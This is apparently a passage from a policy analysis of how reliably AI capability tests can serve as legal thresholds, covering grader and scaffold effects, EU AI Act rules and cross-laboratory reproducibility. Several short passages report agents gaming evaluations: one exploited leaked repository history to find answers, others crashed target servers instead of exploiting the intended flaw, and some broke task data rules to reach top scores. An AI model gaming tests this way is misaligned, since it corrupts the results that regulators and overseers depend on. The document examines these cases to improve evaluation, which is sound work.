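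Automated graders are probably a bigger problem for safety tests. When a language model judges whether an answer is harmful, its verdicts depend on the instructions it is given. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version of the instructions. Changing only the wording shifted the share by an average of 10.8 percentage points across six models. Messing compared three grading models on 141 safety items and attributed 44% of the variance in the average to the choice of grader, but less than 0.5% to the prompt.

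A grader's error rate can change from one agent to the next even when the grader stays the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested graders that read a proposed code repair without running it. They accepted failed repairs more often when the repairs came from more capable agents. Correcting a new agent's score with the grader's error rates on its predecessor increased the error in the comparison between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A regulator that checked its grader against human experts once and then used the same correction for years could make the scores less accurate.

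Programs that check the outcome of a task avoid much of this, but they also make mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 results from four tool-use tests, some graded by programs and others by language models. The experts disagreed with 92 of the grades, or 18.5%.

### How many runs a threshold needs

As in the opening example, the standard uncertainty of an average over n independent runs is

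u = σ / √n

where σ is again the standard deviation of a single run. Four runs halve the error, and it takes sixteen to halve it again.

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for separating two agents. A legal threshold is an exact number with no noise of its own, so the formula for separating one model from a threshold needs half as many runs:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / d)²

Here d is the distance between the model's true score and the threshold. The figure 1.96 means that the tester reaches a decision only if the 95% interval around the average excludes the threshold. The figure 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of reaching one. Rounded up to whole runs, the results are:

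| Standard deviation of one run | 1 point away | 2 points away | 5 points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points (lowest in the SWE-bench study) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 points (median) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.8 points (highest) | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| 4.7 points (the median, with 50 tasks instead of 500) | 177 | 45 | 8 |

These figures assume that the tester already knows σ. A tester who has to estimate it from the same few runs needs about two more.

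The number of runs needed also depends on the legal rule. Suppose the law puts a model in the class when its average is above the threshold, and allows a 5% chance of error. A model with a σ of 1.5 then needs seven runs if it is one point from the threshold and two runs if it is two points away. If the law instead requires a 99% interval and a 99% chance of reaching a decision, the same model needs 55 runs at one point and 14 at two.

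Eighteen runs of 500 tasks are 9,000 attempts, which would cost $9,000 at a hypothetical $1 each. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a test to cost roughly $1,000 at most. The $9,000 is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but long tasks with budgets of tens of millions of tokens would be far more expensive. A shorter test doesn't save money near the threshold, because 177 runs of 50 tasks are 8,850 attempts, almost as many.

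The problem is worst when a test consists of a single long task. If an agent succeeds half the time, it takes about 785 attempts to distinguish its success rate from a threshold five points away. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) estimates that it would take hundreds or thousands of attempts to certify the best of several actions when their success rates differ by 5 to 10 points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. They calculated that distinguishing the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing ranked higher 28% to 44% of the time.

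Their study also gives a reason not to save money by counting only an agent's best run. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. If a law used the best result, someone would have to inspect how the agent achieved it.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Messing separates the variance of a score into parts that shrink with different kinds of averaging. Leaving out the interactions between them, the main parts are

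u² = σ²/n + (task variance)/N + (prompt variance)/P + (grader variance)/G

where P is the number of prompts and G the number of graders. Extra runs reduce only the first term.

| Source of error | Does repeating the same test reduce it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Chance differences between runs | Yes | More runs or more tasks |
| Choice of tasks | No | More tasks |
| Wording of the prompt | No | Averaging over several prompts |
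| Choice of grader | No | Several graders |
| Mistakes that all graders share | No | Human checks on the current model's results |
| Memory, time and token limits | No | Exact settings in the protocol |
| Faulty tasks | No | Repairing or removing them |

Suppose σ is 1.5 points and an unsuitable grader shifts the score by 3 points. Averaging eighteen runs reduces the random error to about 0.35 points, but the total error falls only from 3.4 to 3.0 points. The tester would report a margin of ±0.7 points around a score that was 3 points wrong. In Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored choices such as which grader to use.

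Faulty tasks can cause equally large shifts. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although people and language models had reviewed them before release. The most common defect was a grading program that didn't match the instructions. Fixing the defects raised some scores by more than 10 points.

The choice of tasks matters if the law is about general ability, not just the official questions. For the 51% model, the sampling margin on 500 tasks is ±4.4 points, and even unlimited runs would reduce it only to ±3.3. Repetition helps more when the law compares two models on the same tasks, as the EU's definition implies. In Wang's HumanEval example, averaging repeated runs reduces the standard error of such a comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2. This is an argument for relative thresholds, though their other uncertainties remain.

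### What would settle the dispute

The noise between runs looks tolerable for a test that has several hundred tasks, is graded by a program and runs on fixed computing resources. With a σ of 1.5 points, a single run has more than a 5% chance of misclassifying a model only if the model's true score is within 2.5 points of the threshold. If models' true scores were spread evenly over a 40-point range centred on the threshold, about 12% of models would be that close. Averaging 18 runs would reduce the share at risk to 3%.

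The evidence is much weaker for the tests that a safety law would need most, such as long hacking tasks or judgements about harmful answers. These tests often have few tasks or depend on automated graders, and changing the budget or the grader's instructions can shift their results by 10 points or more.

A legislature could settle the matter for a particular test by first stating how much error it will accept, for instance a 5% chance of misclassifying a model two points from the threshold. The authority would then repeat the whole procedure on different days and fresh servers, using several current models that score near the proposed threshold. The random noise is acceptable if 1.645 × σ/√n is no more than two points, where σ is the standard deviation of scores between runs and n is the number of runs averaged. A σ of 1.5 would meet that standard with two runs, while a σ of 5, roughly that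 of LiveMCPBench, would need 17.

The authority would also have to change the grader, the prompt and the resource limits one at a time, within the range that competent testers consider reasonable, and have experts check a sample of the verdicts. If any of these changes moved a score by more than two points, more runs wouldn't help, and the legislature would have to justify one setting as part of the legal definition, improve the test or accept a wider margin. None of this would establish whether different laboratories could reproduce the result.

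## Whether the law tests a base model or a deployed agent system

Any laboratory that repeats an agent test has to use a scaffold, and a different scaffold can change the score far more than chance does. The law therefore has to state whether a capability trigger applies to the model or to the agent built from it. That choice also affects who owes the duties, because different firms often train the model and build the agent.

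### One model, several scores

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9%, plus or minus 3.6 points, with a scaffold that Scale chose. Its published score with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, is 55.4%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, attribute the 9.5-point gap to the scaffold. But Quesma (2026) lists the higher score as self-reported, so the two scores probably came from different testers, who may also have used different budgets and settings.

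The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, avoided that problem by running two scaffolds itself. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus-2, which gives an agent only a command line, with OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

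With a threshold of 50%, only the largest model would be covered if the law required Terminus-2, but all three would be covered if it required Codex. Gaps of 12 and 15 points are much too large to be due to chance. Terminus-2, the plain scaffold, didn't lower the scores of Anthropic's models in the same way. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% with it, almost exactly what Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points more than Anthropic's figure. Requiring one official scaffold could therefore favour some developers over others.

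Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold could neither shorten the agent's history nor retry failed commands. The second could do both, and the most elaborate also checked each step and could return to an earlier state after a mistake. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold changed them by only 2.5 to 5. This somewhat exaggerates the importance of scaffolds, because the study chose models of similar ability and made the scaffolds deliberately different. With 100 tasks and two runs per combination, each score probably has a chance error of about 2 points, so some of the changes in the models' ranking may be noise.

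Sometimes the scaffold does the work that the test is supposed to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) re-examined their own test, in which an agent downloads trade records, removes duplicates and retries failed requests. The original scaffold did all of this automatically. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two leading models. On one task, seven models submitted perfect records with that scaffold, but their scores ranged from 0 to 1 when they had to do the work themselves.

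The same study ran three models on 15 customer-service tasks from another test, τ-bench, using each of its four built-in scaffolds. GPT-4o solved ten tasks with its best scaffold and six with its worst, a difference of 0.267 in its average score. The models' ranking also changed with the scaffold. However, these results come from a single run of each model and scaffold combination. When the researchers repeated one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, so chance alone produced a difference half as large as the biggest scaffold effect. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The best sign of a real effect is that the ReAct scaffold was the worst for all three models.

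Other comparisons have found little difference. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared two products with its own general-purpose scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It measured each model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR suggests that the products may have no advantage in its tests because their makers designed them for work with a human user, who often checks on the agent.

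Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* (2026) reports a similar result from September, when a team at the research centre imec ran two open-weight models with three scaffolds on 64 tasks. One model solved 28 to 33 tasks, depending on the scaffold, and the other solved 32 or 33. The gain from a better scaffold can range from nothing to about 15 points, so a law can't correct for it by adding a fixed number.

A higher score may also come from leaked answers. The SWE-bench Pro files included each project's full history, where an agent could find the correct repair. One scaffold left the history visible, and according to Morph, a user found that Opus 4.6 exploited it on 21 of 100 tasks. CAIS hid the history before running its own tests.

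### How far scaffolds agree

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an October study, asked whether different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order. The main data were almost 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine agent tests. On a test with many tasks, the study's measure of agreement is roughly

ρ = V(model) / (V(model) + V(match))

V(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, and V(match) is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If ρ is 1, changing the scaffold does not change the ranking. If ρ is close to 0, a ranking from one scaffold is almost no help in predicting the ranking from another.

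Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. A value of 0.151 means that the variance from the match between model and scaffold is more than five times the variance between models. The estimates are rough because most tests used only two scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.577.

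Adding more tasks would not solve this. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. Existing tests therefore compare complete systems much more reliably than the models inside them.

A legal threshold is harder to apply reliably than a ranking. The formula leaves out any effect that a scaffold has on all models equally, because it doesn't change their order. But a scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score could push many of them over a fixed threshold. The study found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every test. This favours a comparative rule like the EU's, provided that testers use the same scaffold for the leading models and the model in question.

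### Four things the law could test

| What the law tests | Who can run the test | Who owes the duty | What happens if a customer adds tools after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare model | Anyone with access to the model | The model's developer | Nothing |
| The model with a standard scaffold | Anyone with access to the model and the published scaffold | The model's developer | Nothing, unless the authority updates the scaffold |
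| The model with the best scaffold anyone can build | Skilled teams, though they can't know when they have found the best one | The model's developer | The model may cross the threshold |
| Each deployed agent system | The firm that assembles it, or an inspector with access | The firm that assembles it | The system needs a new test |

Testing the bare model gives developers the most certainty, and it works well enough for question-and-answer tests. But a legislature worried about autonomous hacking would learn only how well a model without tools answers questions about hacking, not whether it can break into computer systems.

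A standard scaffold solves that problem, but the authority has to keep it the same for everyone. This is difficult even on a leaderboard. According to Scale's notes, its three highest-ranked models used a different scaffold from most of the others, and some models had a limit of 50 turns instead of 250.

An authority could reduce the bias by averaging over several scaffolds. If any two agree to the degree ρ, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) gives the reliability of an average over k of them:

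R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The authority needs one scaffold to reach a reliability of 0.8 when ρ is 0.852, four when ρ is 0.5, and 23 when ρ is 0.151. Using the highest score among a few good scaffolds would probably be better for a safety law, because an attacker would choose the scaffold that works best.

Testing a model with the best scaffold anyone can build would reflect the danger most closely, but the developer's legal status would then depend on what other people invent. Because tests give only a lower bound on ability, the law would also need to say when testing can stop. It could set a time limit for a qualified team, as under a rule-out standard, or require only the best scaffold publicly available on a certain date.

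Testing each deployed system measures what people actually use, but the firm that assembles a system may be unable to carry out the duties. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers, deployers, users and scaffold builders are often different people, whereas existing compute thresholds place obligations only on the developer. A start-up that rents access to a model can restrict its agent's permissions, log its actions and require human approval for risky steps, but it can't guard the model's weights or retrain it. One model could also underlie thousands of systems, and retesting each one whenever someone added a tool would cost far more than testing the model once.

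### Models, systems and modifications in the EU

According to *Recital 97*, the EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately "to enable legal certainty". A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, and a scaffold counts as part of that system. The model's provider bears the systemic-risk duties, while the heavier duties for systems depend mainly on their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a firm that integrates a model into its own system usually takes on no duties for the model, but a firm that modifies the model may.

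The Act does require a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. But the rule does not depend on a capability score. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the purpose and risk class of agentic systems can be hard to determine. A firm could therefore build a much more capable agent without crossing any capability threshold that applies to the agent itself.

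Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that, under the guidelines, the change is presumed significant if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

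The one-third rule applies only to firms other than the original developer. If the original developer trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, as Orrick's comparison notes. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then it limits their obligations to documenting the change.

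The rule is easy to apply, but it measures training compute rather than the resulting change in a model's abilities. A firm might cross the threshold by using a lot of compute to teach a model a new language, but not by using a little to make it better at finding software flaws. Building a scaffold takes no training compute, so it can never count, however much it adds to the model's abilities.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, would measure the change in behaviour instead. Their preferred method estimates the model's level in four broad cognitive abilities before and after the modification, then adds up the absolute differences:

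d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

If d exceeds a threshold, the result counts as a new model. The alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question and correct for chance agreement. That method detects narrow changes better but depends more on the choice of questions. The study treats the choice of threshold as a policy decision, so it sets none for either method.

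As a safety trigger, its preferred method can miss a large improvement in one dangerous skill, and it counts a model that has become worse in the same way as one that has become better. Test error also makes d larger, because absolute differences can't cancel out. If each ability estimate has a standard uncertainty of u, an unchanged model tested twice will appear to have moved by 4.5u on average.

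Like the Commission, Pacchiardi and colleagues classify better prompts, scaffolds and tools as changes around the model, not to it, even when they improve its performance. Replacing the one-third rule with a behavioural test would therefore still not cover third-party scaffolds.

### A model that crosses the threshold after release

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, less than the EU's compute threshold. Suppose the law also has a capability threshold of 50% on a test of 500 hacking tasks. The model scores 44% with the authority's standard scaffold, and the developer releases it as a paid online service. Three months later, a start-up publishes a scaffold that searches code more efficiently and checks its own work. The same model scores 56% with the new scaffold. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, both scores are four standard deviations from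 the threshold, so chance is very unlikely to explain why they fall on opposite sides of it.

If the law tests the bare model or the standard scaffold, the model stays outside the regulated class, and nobody has to do anything about an agent that is well above the threshold. If the law tests the best available scaffold, the developer takes on the duties because of software that it didn't write and may not know about. If the law tests deployed systems, the start-up takes on the duties, including some that it can't perform. Under that rule, a customer who adds a tool to the start-up's agent creates another system that needs a test.

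Under the Commission's guidelines, the start-up has not modified the model. Even if it had also fine-tuned the model with 10^24 operations, it would have used only half of the 2 × 10^24 needed to count as a modification. The Commission could still designate the model, since the criteria in Annex XIII mention the tools a model can access, but the duties would then fall on the model's developer.

A sensible law would probably divide responsibility among the start-up, the authority and the developer. The start-up could have to report the 56% score to the developer and the authority, and the authority could repeat the test. If it confirmed the score, the developer's duties would begin on a date set in the authority's notice, so that nobody broke the law before they could have known about the change. The developer could then monitor its service for hacking or restrict who uses it.

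A developer can't withdraw published weights, so for those models a legislature could instead set a guard band below the threshold. If new scaffolds typically added 12 points within a year, a limit of 38% on the standard test would allow for that gain, but it would also cover models that never improved that much.

### Choosing between them

Two measurements would help a legislature choose. The authority could first test several models near the threshold with, say, five scaffolds each, running every combination ten times. If better scaffolds raised all the models' scores by a similar amount, one standard scaffold would be enough, and the legislature could adjust the threshold. If the gains differed greatly between models, as they did in the CAIS tests, the authority would need several scaffolds.

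The authority could then follow released models for a year and record how far outside scaffolds raised their scores above the best result before release. If the gain was usually close to zero, as METR's results suggest for specialised coding products, testing before release would cover most of the risk. If gains of ten points were common, someone would have to keep testing the agents that people build afterwards. Both measurements should use the dangerous tasks the law covers. Most current evidence comes from coding, browsing and customer service. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on one kind of software flaw suggests gains in hacking can be much larger.

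What the law should test, and who should bear the duty, depends on the duty's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, what matters is what a thief could do with them, so the law should test the model with strong scaffolds and place the duty on the developer. If the purpose is to make an agent ask permission before it acts, the law should test the deployed system and place the duty on the firm that controls its permissions.

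## Whether different testing bodies reach the same result

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but testers often leave some out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch uses 484 tasks, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for instance because their checks need network access. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used 498 tasks in an analysis that NIST published but 489 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

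The omission usually makes little difference. Without the 16 tasks that Epoch omits, GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard would be 59.8% instead of 59.9%. But near a threshold, a small difference can change the result. A model that solves 252 of 500 tasks scores 50.4%. If 11 of the tasks it solved are among those 16, it solves 241 of the remaining 484 and scores 49.8%, which is below a 50% threshold.

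Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely the results of different laboratories agree. It is usually worse, because each laboratory adds its own choices and mistakes to the run-to-run variance:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results in one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' long-run averages, and s_R is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories.

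### When a government and a developer disagree

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on 477 of the test's 500 tasks. The US government's CAISI later published a score of 63.0%. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 tasks that OpenAI left out, it would have scored about 71.5% on the full test, so the missing tasks explain at most 3.4 points of the 11.9-point gap. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) noted that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. If the threshold were 70%, the duties would apply to GPT-5 under OpenAI's score but not under CAISI's. A capability trigger would also give developers, who currently want high scores for marketing, a reason to want low ones.

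DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro mainly over which tests to use. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI placed it about eight months behind the leaders, using tests it had chosen before seeing the results, some of them non-public. CAISI also repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap. Two laboratories can therefore get the same result on each test and still disagree about a model's overall ability, so a law has to specify the list of tests as well as the protocol for each.

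A tester's results may depend on help from the developer. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it used a special prompt from the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could withhold such a prompt.

In that assessment, the same model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, it scored 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the second score had a similar standard error, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so chance might explain it. The two governments published one joint result for each model, so readers can't tell how closely they agreed.

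Laboratories can get different scores from identical runs if they treat cheating differently. NIST defines evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it. On an internal version of the hacking test CVE-Bench, NIST found a 4.8% rate of one kind of cheating, in which models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A protocol has to specify whether such solutions count.

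### Joint tests by government institutes

According to the UK government, ten members set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began with a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

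On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first measured a score of 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the differences to token limits and the way their programs extracted answers from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, which reduced the standard deviation between the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9. This disagreement came from a mistake that a second laboratory could catch. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts and had not agreed how much elicitation to do. The US team, which got the highest score, had spent the most time on its prompt.

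Later exercises mostly divided the work. In the second, in February 2025, the UK ran all the agent tests and other members helped to analyse them, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The third, published in July 2025, concerned only agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe its two strands:

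- In the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests in nine languages, and the members checked the results by hand. France tried another model and a different prompt for the grader. Korea varied the temperature and the size of the model.
- In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on the hacking tests Cybench and Intercode. They began with common settings, and each then changed different ones.

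The cybersecurity strand could have measured whether institutes get the same result, but its main statistical analysis compared temperatures, tools, prompts and token limits, not institutes. It did find faults that would make laboratories' scores differ, because a laboratory that repaired them would report higher scores than one that didn't. A search of the Intercode logs found signs of problems with the test computer in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task description gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

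In the other strand, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and language. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the researchers found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any of the three. They also found no later exercise by the network.

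### Two laboratories, the same scenarios

The best evidence on agents comes from a test that institutes in Singapore and Korea ran outside those exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three agents on 12 office and customer-service scenarios, half of them written by each institute. Both institutes used the same models, grading model and criteria, and ran each scenario ten times per model, but each built its own testing software. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all data safely.

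| Scenarios from | Agent | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points. Part of the remaining gap on the Korean scenarios exists because Singapore chose not to score 17 runs that reached its step limit. If it had counted them as failures, all three pairs would differ by no more than 2 points.

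On the Singaporean scenarios, Agent B scored 23 points higher in Singapore than in Korea, so a 50% threshold would cover it in Singapore and exempt it in Korea. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, though this gap is the largest of six comparisons. Agent B was almost always safe in both laboratories, but it completed the tasks correctly less often in Korea.

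Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on more than 95% of the criteria they checked in each laboratory, so grading is probably not the main reason the results differed. The software differed in several other ways. In Singapore the agent and a simulated user took turns to speak, while in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The institutes kept such differences on purpose, so their results suggest that laboratories could reach different results under a law that specifies the tasks and grading but lets each laboratory choose its software. A complete official protocol should make results more consistent.

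### How other fields get laboratories to agree

Laboratories that test food, water or blood have the same problem, and regulators use three main tools to deal with it. The first is accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. An outside body checks that a laboratory has competent staff, valid methods and a sound way to calculate the uncertainty of its results. Accreditation covers only named types of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't rely on that accreditation for a pesticide test.

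The second is the reference material, a sample whose true value is known within a stated uncertainty. A laboratory that gets the wrong answer for it knows that something is wrong before it tests anything else. The third is the proficiency test, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and gives each a score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores below −3 or above 3 must normally find the cause. If the accepted value in the GSM8K pilot were the average of the final results, 95.8%, and σ were one percentage point, Singapore's first result would score −5.9 and its corrected result 0.4.

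| Tool | Equivalent for AI | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Approval to run a named capability test | AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations; proposed federal licences |
| Reference material | A fixed open-weight model with an agreed score | Informal checks, such as CAISI's repeat of DeepSeek's GPQA test |
| Proficiency test | Several laboratories test the same model without seeing each other's results | The 2024 pilot and the test by Singapore and Korea, but no regular programme |

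AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, including access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Meeting these conditions makes a good test possible but doesn't show that the tester's result is correct. CAISI's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (January 2026) gives voluntary advice on choosing, running and reporting tests, which could become the basis for an accreditation scheme.

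AI testing has one advantage over food testing because every laboratory can receive an exact copy of an open-weight model, and the copy doesn't spoil. A closed model is harder to use as a reference because the developer can change it or the way it runs. One reference model would not be enough. Singapore and Korea agreed closely on agents A and C, so a proficiency test with only those two would have missed the 23-point gap on agent B.

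### Licensed and embedded evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would create licensed private evaluators called independent verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that the largest developers would each have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Its regular task would be to judge whether the developer's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough. That judgement is harder to standardise than a test score, so two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions even if they agreed on every score.

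The developer chooses and pays its evaluator, so an evaluator that reports unwelcome results may lose the contract, and with so few very large developers it might not find another. King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that evaluators would still want to protect their reputations and could lose their licences for biased or shoddy work. The reputation argument is weak, because King expects developers to avoid evaluators who are slow, incompetent or expensive, and a lenient evaluator need not be any of these. The threat of losing a licence is more convincing, but it works only if the government can detect leniency. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the evaluators' independence every year, but a yearly report on the market is unlikely to catch a biased test of one model.

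An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a second group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could apply all three measures to AI evaluators, although random assignment requires several qualified evaluators.

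Embedded evaluators work inside a company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six METR staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

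This access helps with elicitation because an insider can learn which prompts and settings work best. METR's presence at both companies could also make their results easier to compare. But the arrangements are voluntary, and Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are not fully independent if someone else controls the resources they need. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't end the arrangement. Embedded staff could run an official test well, but an outside laboratory would still have to repeat some of their tests to find errors caused by the company's own systems.

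### Retesting a disputed result

In the UK, an official who takes a food sample for analysis normally divides it into three parts. One goes to the official analyst, one goes to the owner, and the third stays sealed so that the Government Chemist can test it as referee if the two disagree. EU law gives food businesses a similar right to a second expert opinion at their own expense, but the authorities can act against a danger without waiting for it. In anti-doping, officials divide an athlete's sample into A and B bottles before testing. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample, and the finding is overturned if the B sample doesn't confirm it.

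The sealed sample for an AI model would be an exact copy of the weights, together with the scaffold, tasks, settings and complete logs. The developer could keep the weights on its own secure computers, and the authority could record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The referee could then work in two steps:

1. It regrades the original logs, which is cheap and would catch errors like the one in Singapore's GSM8K score.
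2. If the dispute continues, it runs the whole protocol again on the sealed copy, with its own staff and on computers that it controls.

The referee also needs to know how much disagreement is normal. If s_R is 2 points, two competent laboratories will differ by more than 5.5 points (1.96 × √2 × 2) only 5% of the time. Only a larger gap is a reason to look for a mistake, so the law would have to specify which result counts when the gap is smaller.

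The anti-doping rule would be a poor guide for that choice. Suppose a model's true score is 51%, the threshold is 50% and s_R is 2 points. One test has a 69% chance of putting the model in the regulated class. If the developer can demand a retest after every high score, and the model is regulated only when both tests put it in that class, the chance falls to 48%. That bias makes sense when the aim is to protect an athlete from a false accusation, but not when missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. The chance would return to 69% if the authority had an equal right to retest low scores and the second result were final for both sides.

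### Measuring the spread between laboratories

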